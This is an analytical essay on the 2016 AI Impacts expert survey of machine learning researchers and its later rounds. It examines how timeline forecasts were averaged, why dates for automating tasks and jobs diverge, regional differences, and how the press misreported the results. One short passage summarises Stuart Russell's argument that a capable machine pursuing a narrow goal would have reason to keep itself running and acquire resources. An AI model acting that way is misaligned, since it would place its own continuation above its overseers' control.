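The headline figure of 45 years for HLMI is the point where this average curve reaches 50%. The paper calls such dates medians, which can confuse readers because the dates are not the median respondent's answers. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer was 40 years.

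Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives absurd results. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from the 2023 round. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 70, but the mean was about 784,000. Grace and colleagues had recorded "never" as 100 million years, so a handful of such answers dominated the mean. A probability must be between 0% and 100%, so no single person's answer can dominate an average of probabilities in this way.

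The paper's graph of the average curve has a shaded band, calculated by a method called bootstrapping. The team drew a new sample at random from the real respondents, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the average curve. They did this 10,000 times. At each future year, the band covers the middle 95% of the results.

The band shows how much the average might have changed if a different sample of similar researchers had responded. It doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, or a range in which HLMI has a 95% chance of arriving. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. Adamczewski calculates that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

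### Three forecasters

An example with three invented people shows what averaging does. Anna's 50% date is 10 years away, Boris's is 40 and Clara's is 200. Each has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with *k* equal to 1:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the person's 50% date. Boris, for example, gives a 50% chance within 40 years and 75% within 80.

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
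|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Boris | 6.1 years | 40 years | 133 years |
| Clara | 30 years | 200 years | 664 years |
| Average curve | 3.7 years | 36 years | 350 years |

The average curve reaches 50% at about 36 years. Anna gives a 92% chance that the event will have happened by then, Boris 46% and Clara 12%. That date is fairly close to Boris's own 50% date, so the method represents the middle of the group reasonably well.

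The early part of the curve depends mostly on Anna's answer. The average reaches 10% at about 3.7 years, well before Boris's 10% date of about six years. At 3.7 years, Anna gives the event a 23% chance, Boris 6% and Clara 1%, so Anna accounts for about three quarters of the total. If her 50% date had been one year away instead of 10, with the other answers unchanged, the group's 10% date would have dropped to about six months. Its 50% date would have dropped much less, from 36 years to 30.

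Clara also has this kind of influence on the average in the later years. Anna and Boris are almost certain by year 350, but the average has only just reached 90% because Clara is still at 70%.

This isn't necessarily a flaw. If nobody can tell which of the three is the best forecaster, Anna may be right, and a cautious government should take that into account. But an early 10% date may only mean that a minority of respondents expect the event soon, even if the typical respondent gives it less than a 10% chance by then.

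The 2016 results look very much like this. On the average curve, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. But the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format put the 10% date 15 years away, and the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave HLMI only a 1% chance within 10 years. The respondents who expected HLMI earliest must have strongly influenced the nine-year figure.

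### How much the method matters

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dafoe and their co-authors combined the same kind of answers differently. They took the median of everyone's *k* and the median of everyone's *θ*, and drew a single curve from those two numbers. For Anna, Boris and Clara, this method would give Boris's curve. The researchers wanted a method that was less sensitive to outliers, and they cited evidence that this one produces more accurate forecasts. But the median *k* and the median *θ* may come from two different people, so the resulting curve may not resemble anyone's view.

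This method gives a 50% date for HLMI of 2058 instead of 2061 when applied to the 2016 answers. That three-year difference is much smaller than the disagreement among respondents, so the averaging method can't explain the 2016 headline result.

Adamczewski examined the choices more thoroughly, using the 2023 answers. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents his report and his code, which anyone can use to try other choices.

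Adamczewski began with the gamma curves and found that many fitted badly. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He blames least squares, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere, although going from 94% to 99% is a much larger change of belief than going from 50% to 55%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He then tried a different measure of error, as well as curves of his own design that pass through all three points. (He developed these curves for a commercial forecasting tool, and their full details are proprietary.) Neither change made much difference to the combined result. Most of the original fits were acceptable, but he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones apparently had so little effect.

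He also replaced the mean with the median, taking the middle respondent's probability for each year. The 50% dates for tasks and for jobs hardly changed, but the median gave later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Anna, Boris and Clara show the same pattern. Boris is always in the middle, so the median curve is his, with a 10% date of 6.1 years instead of 3.7 and a 90% date of 133 years instead of 350.

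Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is better as "very low". A third method, which some forecasters recommend, is to average the odds in a way that gives more weight to extreme answers. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and this method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, while the other method falls to 1%. Giving her answer that much weight makes sense if she has good reason to be so sure, but it is risky if she is overconfident. Adamczewski couldn't use this method for his main result because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% can reduce the whole result to zero.

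The choice of question moves the 50% date far more than any of this. In 2023, people who got the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and people who got fixed years put it 34 years away. The difference between tasks and jobs was larger still. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, which are 69 years apart. Adamczewski argues that these are two versions of one question and should have one answer, so he pooled the responses with equal weight:

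| Combined forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Jobs (full automation of labor), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and jobs together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table gives 2110 for jobs, where the original report gave 2116.)

Pooling moves the 50% date for tasks 26 years later. The pooled 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone because the median ignores how late the latest forecasts are. With a mean, a minority of very late forecasts can keep the curve low for centuries.

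One objection to pooling is that it may produce a date, 2073, that hardly anyone who answered either question believes. Adamczewski accepts that the separate results should remain available, but he expects readers to remember a single number and, given two, many to take the one that suits them. He also notes that the original team already pools the two question formats, even though they produce very different dates. His argument is fair, but it also applies to his own result, because weighting tasks and jobs equally is a convention and a different weighting would give a different year.

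Of his proposed changes, Adamczewski is most confident about showing how widely respondents differ, which doesn't affect the dates. In his pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. He advises against reporting the 50% date alone, and if there is room for only one sentence, he would give the 20% and 80% dates instead.

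## What did the 2016 survey find?

The average forecast from 259 people gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years of 2016 (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061), according to Grace and colleagues in their paper on the 2023 round. The year 2025 has passed without HLMI, an outcome that had a 90% chance under the forecast. Researchers have since come to expect HLMI sooner. In answers from December 2024, the 50% date was 2042, as Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

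Another 97 people answered the question about the full automation of labor. On average, they gave it a 10% chance of happening within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138).

### Why the paper also gives 2057

The paper contains a second 50% date for HLMI. When Grace and colleagues compare their respondents with those of another survey, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, they use 2057 and don't say why it differs from the headline. AI Impacts explains that 2057 is the plain median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, with no fitted curves and no averaging. (That median was 40 years, and 40 years from 2016 is 2056, so somebody presumably counted from 2017.)

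This figure excludes respondents who got the fixed-years format. Their median answers were a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 40. So the typical respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2056 in one format and a 30% chance in the other. The team had assigned the formats at random, so the difference most likely comes from the wording of the question.

The 2061 date summarizes the survey better because it includes both groups. The 2057 date is better for comparison with older surveys, most of which used fixed probabilities. The four-year difference is small compared with the disagreement among the respondents.

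### Asia and North America

Researchers' estimates of when HLMI would exist varied widely, and many didn't realize how much they disagreed. AI Impacts reports that more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date. Some may never have compared estimates with colleagues. A third of respondents said they had thought about the timing only a little or very little, while 39% had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

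The clearest pattern in the disagreement was geographical. Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had taken their first degree, as a rough stand-in for country of origin. The average curve reached 50% at 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and at 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap was wider still between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Many people with Asian degrees were working or studying elsewhere by 2016, so this is a difference between people's backgrounds and not necessarily between laboratories on the two continents.

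A gap like this can have a dull explanation. If respondents from Asia had mostly been students, and students everywhere expected HLMI early, region would only seem to matter. The team checked with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The factors were region, gender, citations, seniority and question format, and the quantity to be predicted was the logarithm of the number of years to each person's 50% date. Adding to a logarithm means multiplying the original number. The coefficient for North America, measured against Asia, was 1.05, and

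*e*^1.05 ≈ 2.9

so a respondent from North America gave a date about 2.9 times as far off as an otherwise similar respondent from Asia. If the respondent from Asia said 20 years, the model would predict about 57 for the North American. The standard error was 0.21, which makes any multiple between about 1.9 and 4.3 reasonably compatible with the data. Europeans fell in between, at about 1.7 times the Asian figure.

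Researchers' citation counts and seniority did not predict the dates they gave, though a sample of this size could have missed small effects. This slightly eases concern about non-response bias, because the people who answered were more junior and less cited than those who did not. It also suggests that listening to the most experienced researchers would not settle the disagreement.

The regional gap appeared again in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that people with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people with degrees from North America. The true figure is probably nearer 39%, because the paper seems to report its coefficients directly as percentages. For question format, it reports a coefficient of −0.57 as "57% shorter", but −0.57 on a log scale means 43% shorter. Testing many factors also makes it likely that some will look significant by chance, and Zhang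 and her co-authors warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for this.

Chance is a poor explanation for the 2016 gap, since the North American coefficient was five times its standard error. But the gap was smaller in the 2023 round, when respondents from Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group.

Grace and colleagues don't offer a reason for the difference, and I know of no data in the survey that would supply one.

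The 45-year figure averages over a sample in which about 30% had studied in Asia and 25% in North America. If all the respondents had answered like those who had studied in North America, the same method would have given 74 years.

### Jobs and narrow tasks

The people who answered the question about full automation first gave dates for four occupations. On the average curves, machines had a 50% chance of being able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. The table shows the median answers from each question format, followed by the 50% dates from the average curves for each region, in years from 2016.

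| Occupation | Median answer for a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 75% | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 years | 60% | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 30 years | 20% | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 1% | 109 | 80 | 124 |

Respondents thought their own job would be by far the hardest of the four to automate. They may be better judges of this job because they know what it involves. But it may also have seemed harder to them because they notice its complications and know less about those of other jobs, such as surgery and retail sales.

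The forecasts for automating the work of AI researchers also show how much the question format can matter. People who named years gave a median of 50 years. People who named probabilities gave a median chance of only 1% within 20 years and 10% within 50, which raised the combined estimate to around a century. Even the 50-year estimate is later than the 40 years respondents gave for HLMI, although HLMI would have to include AI research.

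Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates than North Americans for all four jobs, but for truck drivers the difference was less than six months. The two groups seem to have agreed about self-driving trucks, which companies were already testing on roads, and disagreed about more distant technologies. The evidence for this is weak, because the 97 people were spread over several regions, with perhaps 25 or 30 in each. Europeans gave the earliest date for AI researchers, which may just be noise.

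Respondents expected machines to manage narrow tasks much sooner. They expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years. They estimated that nine more would reach a 50% chance of being feasible in 10 to 18 years, and the other three in 33 to 43 years. Those three were writing a bestseller, matching the best entrants in a university mathematics competition, and doing publishable mathematical research.

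These researchers thought machines would probably manage 29 of the 32 tasks by about 2034, but would need more than another 25 years to manage everything. They therefore expected a long run of successes on narrow tasks while HLMI was still decades away.

### What would follow HLMI

The team asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to say what would happen next, so the answers are not forecasts for particular years.

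| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |

These are medians of answers from 213 to 225 people. Grace and colleagues summarize the two-year answers by calling explosive progress "possible but improbable". That is fair for the typical respondent, but opinions differed widely. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1% to 25% for vastly better machines within two years, and 5% to 50% for dramatically faster progress.

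The question about vastly better machines is broader than a question about superintelligence, though the two are easy to confuse. Under its full wording, which AI Impacts reproduces, machines are vastly better if they are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that was no more capable than a good lawyer but did the work for a thousandth of the price would qualify. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is harder to reach, so a respondent who gave 10% here could consistently have given superintelligence a much lower probability.

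Respondents also judged whether the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. Half of respondents thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely.

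That argument depends on how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it. The team had asked a similar question, about how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much researcher effort. The median answer was 30% less. If progress is proportional to effort raised to some fixed power, that power is about 0.5, so ten times the effort would speed progress up only about threefold, and a tenfold speed-up would take nearly 90 times the effort. An increase that large would be hard to achieve with people, but perhaps not with copies of a program. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the halving that the 71 respondents considered, so it can only illustrate why someone might find the argument plausible or not.

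Respondents thought AI's progress had depended more on better algorithms and cheaper computing than on effort. They estimated that AI would have made 50% less progress if algorithms had improved half as much, or if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. They put the loss at 40% for less training data or less funding. About two thirds said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, and about a tenth said it had been slower. Their median career was six years, so most were comparing the early 2010s with the middle of the decade.

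### Good and bad outcomes

Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median probabilities were:

| Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% |

The column adds up to 80% rather than 100% because the median for each outcome can come from a different person, so no one may have given this exact set of answers. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, avoided this problem by plotting each of 355 researchers' answers in a separate column.

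The typical respondent was optimistic, giving good outcomes about three times the probability of bad ones. But half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome in the same category as human extinction. AI Impacts finds it notable that a group of scientists would say this about a project they know well, but adds that it could "easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely but not impossible may write 5% without considering whether 1% or 0.1% would be closer. When Zhang and her co-authors asked a similar group the same question in 2019, the median was 2%.

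The 5% is conditional on HLMI existing, has no deadline, and covers any extremely bad result, so it also isn't the chance of human extinction from AI. The team gave extinction only as an example, and a respondent could have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship.

### Safety research

In the survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had in 2016, 12% wanted it to have less, and the rest were content with its current priority. The team defined this research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than making it more capable. Its examples included studying long-term threats to human existence, making algorithms easier to interpret, and working out policies to spread the benefits of AI. Respondents who wanted more of this research could therefore have been worried about human extinction or about more ordinary problems,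 such as unexplained decisions on bank loans.

The survey also included questions about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He argues that a very capable machine will pursue the goal its makers give it, which may leave out things they care about. For example, a machine told only to maximize a factory's output would have no reason to leave any water in the river. It would also benefit from keeping itself running and acquiring resources, because both help with almost any task.

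Seventy percent of respondents agreed that the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 39% called it very important or among the most important in the field. But 63% said it was less valuable to work on the problem now than on other problems in AI, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. The results support the premises, but most respondents disagreed with the conclusion that people should already be working on the problem. AI Impacts nevertheless describes the results as "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of arguments about AI safety.

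The dates they forecast may explain some of this, since a problem with machines that are 40 years away can seem like someone else's responsibility. The team also asked respondents to describe the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI, and 74 answered. Thirteen said people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress, and two said people overestimate it.

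## Why did a question about jobs get a much later date than one about tasks?

In the 2016 survey's average forecasts, HLMI had a 50% chance of existing by 2061, and the full automation of labor had a 50% chance by 2138. The second date is 77 years later, but by the survey's definitions it should be no later than the first.

### What the definitions imply

HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under the definition reproduced in Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 round, an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point when every occupation has become fully automatable, meaning that machines "could be built to carry out the task" better and at lower cost than people. Respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

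A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, operates, and explains the result to the family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these. The surgeon also has to fit these tasks together and cope when something goes wrong, but that is itself a task, so HLMI covers it too. The definition of full automation even refers to an occupation as "the task".

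So if HLMI exists, every job can be automated. The reverse is less certain, because people also do things that are nobody's occupation. Full automation is also slightly easier in another way, since it requires only that the machines could be built. For any year *t*, then,

P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

and the 50% date for jobs should be the same as the date for tasks or earlier. The survey's average forecasts are the other way round, at the 10% date as well as the 50% date.

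AI Impacts says that HLMI cannot logically come before full automation. Grace and her co-authors are more cautious in their paper on the 2023 survey. They call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable" and say that HLMI seems either to imply full automation or to suggest that it is close. Even if HLMI only suggests that full automation is close, a gap of 77 years is very surprising.

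The survey team put the two questions to different participants, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, so the gap between the dates could arise without any respondent contradicting themselves. But because the team assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views on average.

### The answers before any averaging

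The raw answers show the gap just as clearly. The table gives the median answers from 2016, which AI Impacts published, and 2023, which Adamczewski lists.

| Median answer | Tasks, 2016 | Jobs, 2016 | Tasks, 2023 | Jobs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
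| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 30% | 3% | 50% | 10% |

In 2016, the median respondent who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, or a 50% chance of full automation 90 years away. (Grace and colleagues give 100 years for full automation in a table in the 2017 paper. AI Impacts gives 100 years for a different question, about the last occupation to be automated, so the paper may contain a copying error.)

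The gap was even wider among respondents who named probabilities. The typical respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and full automation a 0.01% chance. The average curve for full automation still reaches 10% at 20 years, so a minority who thought it could come early must have pulled the average up.

The 2023 answers are hard to reconcile in another way. The typical person who named years for tasks was 90% sure that machines would outperform people at every task within 50 years, but the typical person who named years for jobs gave only a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every job within 40 years.

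The jobs group had also answered several other questions before the one about all occupations. They gave dates for the four named occupations, from truck driver to AI researcher, then for an existing occupation of their own choosing that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The tasks group started with the question about HLMI, and the questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came later in the survey.

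### Years or probabilities

The format of the question had a separate effect, which is why the chance of HLMI within 40 years is 50% in one row of the 2016 answers and 30% in another.

The 2017 paper measures this effect with the same regression that compared regions. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format is −0.34 on a logarithmic scale, and

*e*^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71

so people who named years gave dates about 0.7 times as far away as otherwise similar people who named probabilities. If someone's answers in the fixed-years format implied a date 60 years away, the model would predict about 43 years in the other format. The standard error was 0.17, so the true multiple could be anything from about 0.5 to almost 1.

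That estimate would be weak evidence on its own, but AI Impacts found the same effect for HLMI, for most of the tasks and occupations, and in earlier trials with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The effect was larger in 2023, when HLMI came out twice as far away under the fixed-years format as under the other format. Adamczewski gives an example from that round. The median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance that retail sales would be automated within 20 years. Among respondents asked for years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% within 20 years or sooner.

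One possible reason for the difference between the formats is that people who are unsure tend to write small numbers, which would make the dates earlier when a question asks for a number of years and later when it asks for a probability. This is only a guess, but it matches the direction of the difference.

The format can't explain the gap between tasks and jobs, because the team split both the tasks group and the jobs group between the two formats and the gap appears in each. The change from tasks to jobs also had a larger effect, making the 2016 average forecast 2.7 times as far away, compared with about 1.4 times for the change of format.

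### Explanations that don't go far enough

Expectations of disaster alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", so the jobs group may have allowed for wars and economic collapse. But in 2016 the median chance was 30% for HLMI within 40 years and 3% for full automation within 50. If disruption alone had reduced the first figure to the second, the jobs group must have put the chance of a disaster that halts AI research at about 90%. That doesn't fit with the group's answers about retail sales, where the median chance of automation rose from 60% within 20 years to 91.5% within 50.

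Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and mostly mental work when they read "tasks". The paper on the 2023 round mentions this possibility, but other results from that round count against it. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. The life, physical and social sciences had 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians 56, management 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media 39. Some of these jobs need skilled hands, but most computer and mathematical work is done at a desk. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, but put full automation 93 years away.

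A third possibility is that people answered the question about jobs as if it were about adoption. A researcher might believe that a machine could do a judge's work but doubt that any country would let it. The wording ruled out this reading, but Grace and her co-authors suspect, from their experience testing questions, that some respondents adopted it anyway. That would explain why opinion about jobs was so polarized. Adamczewski found that by 2080 the respondents' curves for full automation formed two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, as if some people were thinking of a different event. The answers about tasks never split so sharply.

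However, adoption is unlikely to be the main cause. Trucking has safety regulators and drivers who would resist losing their jobs, yet the 2016 respondents put the 50% date for truck drivers only 10 years away. Many people would insist on a human for legal work and social work, but neither was among the five most common categories of job that respondents in 2023 expected to be automated last. Few respondents thought any job would be safe forever. The mean answer in 2023 was about 784,000 years, with "never" counted as 100 million years, which implies that only about three of the nearly 400 people who named years answered "never".

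### Hard cases and the word "task"

A more promising explanation is that the earlier questions drew the jobs group's attention to the obstacles. Machines can't do all jobs until they can do the hardest one, and the jobs group had just been made to think about that job. In 2016 their median 50% date was 100 years away for the last occupation and 90 years away for all occupations, so many of them probably gave nearly the same answer twice. (The second figure should logically be no lower than the first.) The tasks group had no such prompt, and a person who reads "every task" without one may picture typical tasks and forget the exceptions.

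There is some evidence that the tasks group did forget them. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as those with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, within 27 years. That is three years longer than they gave for HLMI, which is supposed to include every task. The comparison isn't exact, because HLMI only requires machines to be better than people at such problems, and people mostly fail to solve them. Still, respondents who had such problems in mind would probably have given HLMI a later date.

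Even the hard tasks that the survey team named got much earlier dates than hard jobs did. The latest forecast for any of the 32 milestones in 2016 was 43 years, for autonomously doing mathematical research that top journals would publish, which is most of a research mathematician's job. The average forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. Machines had to do a job cheaply, which wasn't required for milestones, but it is hard to believe that cost alone would add 40 to 80 years. Calling something a job seems to make people think it is harder to automate, even when the question names a single job rather than all jobs.

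One reason may be how machine learning researchers use the word "task." They usually mean a problem with a data set and a score, such as labeling photographs. They have seen machines master many of these, so "every task" may suggest a long list of similar problems. "Occupation" suggests a person who has to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and take responsibility for the result.

The survey's indirect method, which projects the past pace of progress in each respondent's own research area forward, gave a result that fits this explanation. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. We would expect the projection to be close to the HLMI figure if respondents judged HLMI by progress on the kinds of tasks they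 study. This doesn't confirm that the earlier date is right, because the projection concerns single research areas, doesn't require machines to be better or cheaper than people, and assumes the pace of progress won't change.

### No settled belief

All of these explanations work only if a few words or some earlier questions can move a researcher's forecast by decades. That would be unlikely if most researchers had a firm date in mind. But someone who has never thought about when machines might do everything has to come up with an answer on the spot, using whatever the questionnaire has just brought to mind. A third of the 2016 respondents said they had given the timing of HLMI little thought.

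The paper on the 2023 round cites a more extreme case from a study by Karger and co-authors, in which college graduates estimated the risk of AI destroying humanity. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million than those who saw no examples. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise and mathematical training may protect them from an effect that large, but the thousandfold difference in the 2016 answers suggests that the protection is limited.

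Researchers' lack of a settled belief explains why wording affects their answers so much, while the hard cases and the associations of "task" and "occupation" explain why the date for jobs is later. The available results fit this combination better than they fit any single cause.

Grace and colleagues write in both versions of the 2023 paper that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". The journal version has a shorter list of possible explanations. It keeps the disruption clause, the earlier questions about jobs and the possibility that respondents don't connect tasks with occupations, but drops physical work and adoption. Portfolio reports that, for the 2024 round, the researchers still found the reason unclear and thought that differences in definitions and questions might contribute.

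### The gap in later rounds

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey:

| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap | Years to full automation ÷ years to HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

(The journal version of the 2023 paper gives 2136 for full automation in the 2016 round, although 122 years from 2016 is 2138.)

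Chance can't explain the gap, because it has recurred across surveys and the 2023 figures come from many more people: 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation, compared with 259 and 97 in 2016. The gap has grown proportionally in every round, and in 2024 full automation was expected to take about four times as long as HLMI. The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but this is misleading because both dates have moved closer to the present.

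Repeating the survey has not revealed the cause, because in at least the first three rounds the jobs group got a different definition, a series of earlier questions and no disruption clause. To separate these effects, the team could ask some people about full automation without first mentioning any particular job, and ask others about HLMI after they name the hardest task they can think of. If the earlier questions caused the gap, the first group's dates should become much earlier and the second group's much later. If the word "occupation" caused it, neither group's dates should change much.

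### What the disagreement implies

The two dates are rival answers to nearly the same question. No one forecast that machines would master every task around the middle of the century and then need several more decades to master the jobs, and that forecast would make no sense under the survey's definitions. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 implies at least a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job by then, while a 50% chance for jobs by 2138 implies at most a 50% chance of HLMI by that year.

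Neither group is obviously the better guide. The jobs group had thought about hard cases, which is the right approach to a question about "all" jobs. But their median estimate of the chance that the last occupation would be automated within 20 years was 0%, which is too confident for a question on which experts differ so much. The tasks group left more room for surprise but may have overlooked the hardest tasks. There is also no particular reason to think the truth lies halfway between them, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

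The gap gives a rough lower limit on how wrong these forecasts can be. If a change of wording moves the 50% date by 77 years, at least one of the two dates must be decades away from any consistent forecast. The shaded band around the survey's average curve doesn't include this kind of error.

Wording had more effect than even region, the strongest pattern in the survey. Respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI, the question about tasks, 30 years away and full automation, the question about jobs, 104 years away, while those who had studied in North America put them 74 and 169 years away. The Asian group gave the earlier date on both questions, but it would seem the more cautious one if its answer about jobs were compared with the North American answer about tasks.

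Comparisons between groups or survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the wording stays the same. A survey can show that one group expects full automation sooner than another, or that a forecast has moved since the previous round, even if nobody knows which wording gives the right year. The 2016 answers are much less helpful for planning around a particular date, because they are compatible with machines being able to do everything in the 2060s or still being unable to in the 2130s.

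## How have the 2017 results been reported and used in argument?

The 2017 paper reached many people outside machine learning. Altmetric, a company that tracks how often people mention research online, ranked it 16th among the year's most discussed papers. By November 15, 2017, 4,708 tweets and 137 news stories had mentioned it, according to NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017). Grace and colleagues list the BBC, Newsweek, New Scientist, MIT Technology Review, Business Insider and The Economist among the outlets that covered it. Most people who have heard of the survey probably know it from such reports or quotations, many of which changed what the respondents had said.

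### A chance becomes a date

The British radio station LBC (2017) began its report by saying that AI would beat humans at everything "in less than 50 years". Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* correctly gave a 50% chance in its first sentence, but its headline omitted the probability and presented the result as a prediction. On the average forecast, HLMI was as likely to arrive after 2061 as before it, so someone who predicts that it will arrive by 2060 is claiming much more than the forecast did.

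This mistake led at least one critic to attack a claim that the respondents hadn't made. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, took from New Scientist the idea that researchers predicted HLMI for around 2060. It replied that computers of the present kind would never write good poems, mourn or show compassion. But a researcher could give HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 and still think it quite possible that the blogger was right.

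The same post mentions a tweet by Elon Musk, who thought the prediction was wrong and expected HLMI around 2030 or 2040. The average forecast put the chance of HLMI by those years between 10% and 50%. Musk was more confident than the average respondent, but his dates were well within the range respondents considered possible.

Weller and Gould's Business Insider article, *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017), gives no probabilities. It says that AI is "slated to take over" truck driving by 2027 and surgery by 2053, which makes the forecasts sound like scheduled events. It also says that AI could automate all human tasks by 2051 and all jobs by 2136. The date for tasks should be 2061, so 2051 is probably an arithmetic error.

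The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) correctly reports a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, but adds that the experts "believed all jobs would be fully automated in the next 120 years". A reader would conclude that the respondents were unsure about tasks and certain about jobs, but the 120-year figure is also the date by which they gave a 50% chance.

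The paper's abstract is partly to blame. It says researchers "predict AI will outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years", then lists years for six activities without explaining that each is the year by which the chance of reaching the milestone is 50%. Two of the six, writing a bestseller by 2049 and working as a surgeon by 2053, were more than ten years away. Reporters largely copied the list. Single years are easier to print than the ranges in the body of the paper, where a chart shows the years over which the chance of each milestone rises from 25% to 75%.

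The abstract also leaves out the 10% chance of HLMI within nine years, as do Weller and Gould and the World Economic Forum. This was arguably the most newsworthy number in the paper, since it meant that machines might outperform people at everything by 2025. Without it, the forecast seems to rule out HLMI for several decades. Coverage of the 2023 round was better in this respect. VentureBeat reported the 10% date for HLMI, 2027, in the same sentence as the 50% date, 2047.

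### Ability becomes unemployment

The respondents estimated when machines could do particular tasks, not when people would lose their jobs. The World Economic Forum's title is about when a robot will take the reader's job, and Weller and Gould tell readers not to expect a human at the wheel of a large truck by 2027. Digital Journal wrote that robots would perform most surgery by 2053. The World Economic Forum also cited its own forecast that 5 million jobs would disappear by 2020, but that forecast was about actual employment, while the survey was about what machines could do.

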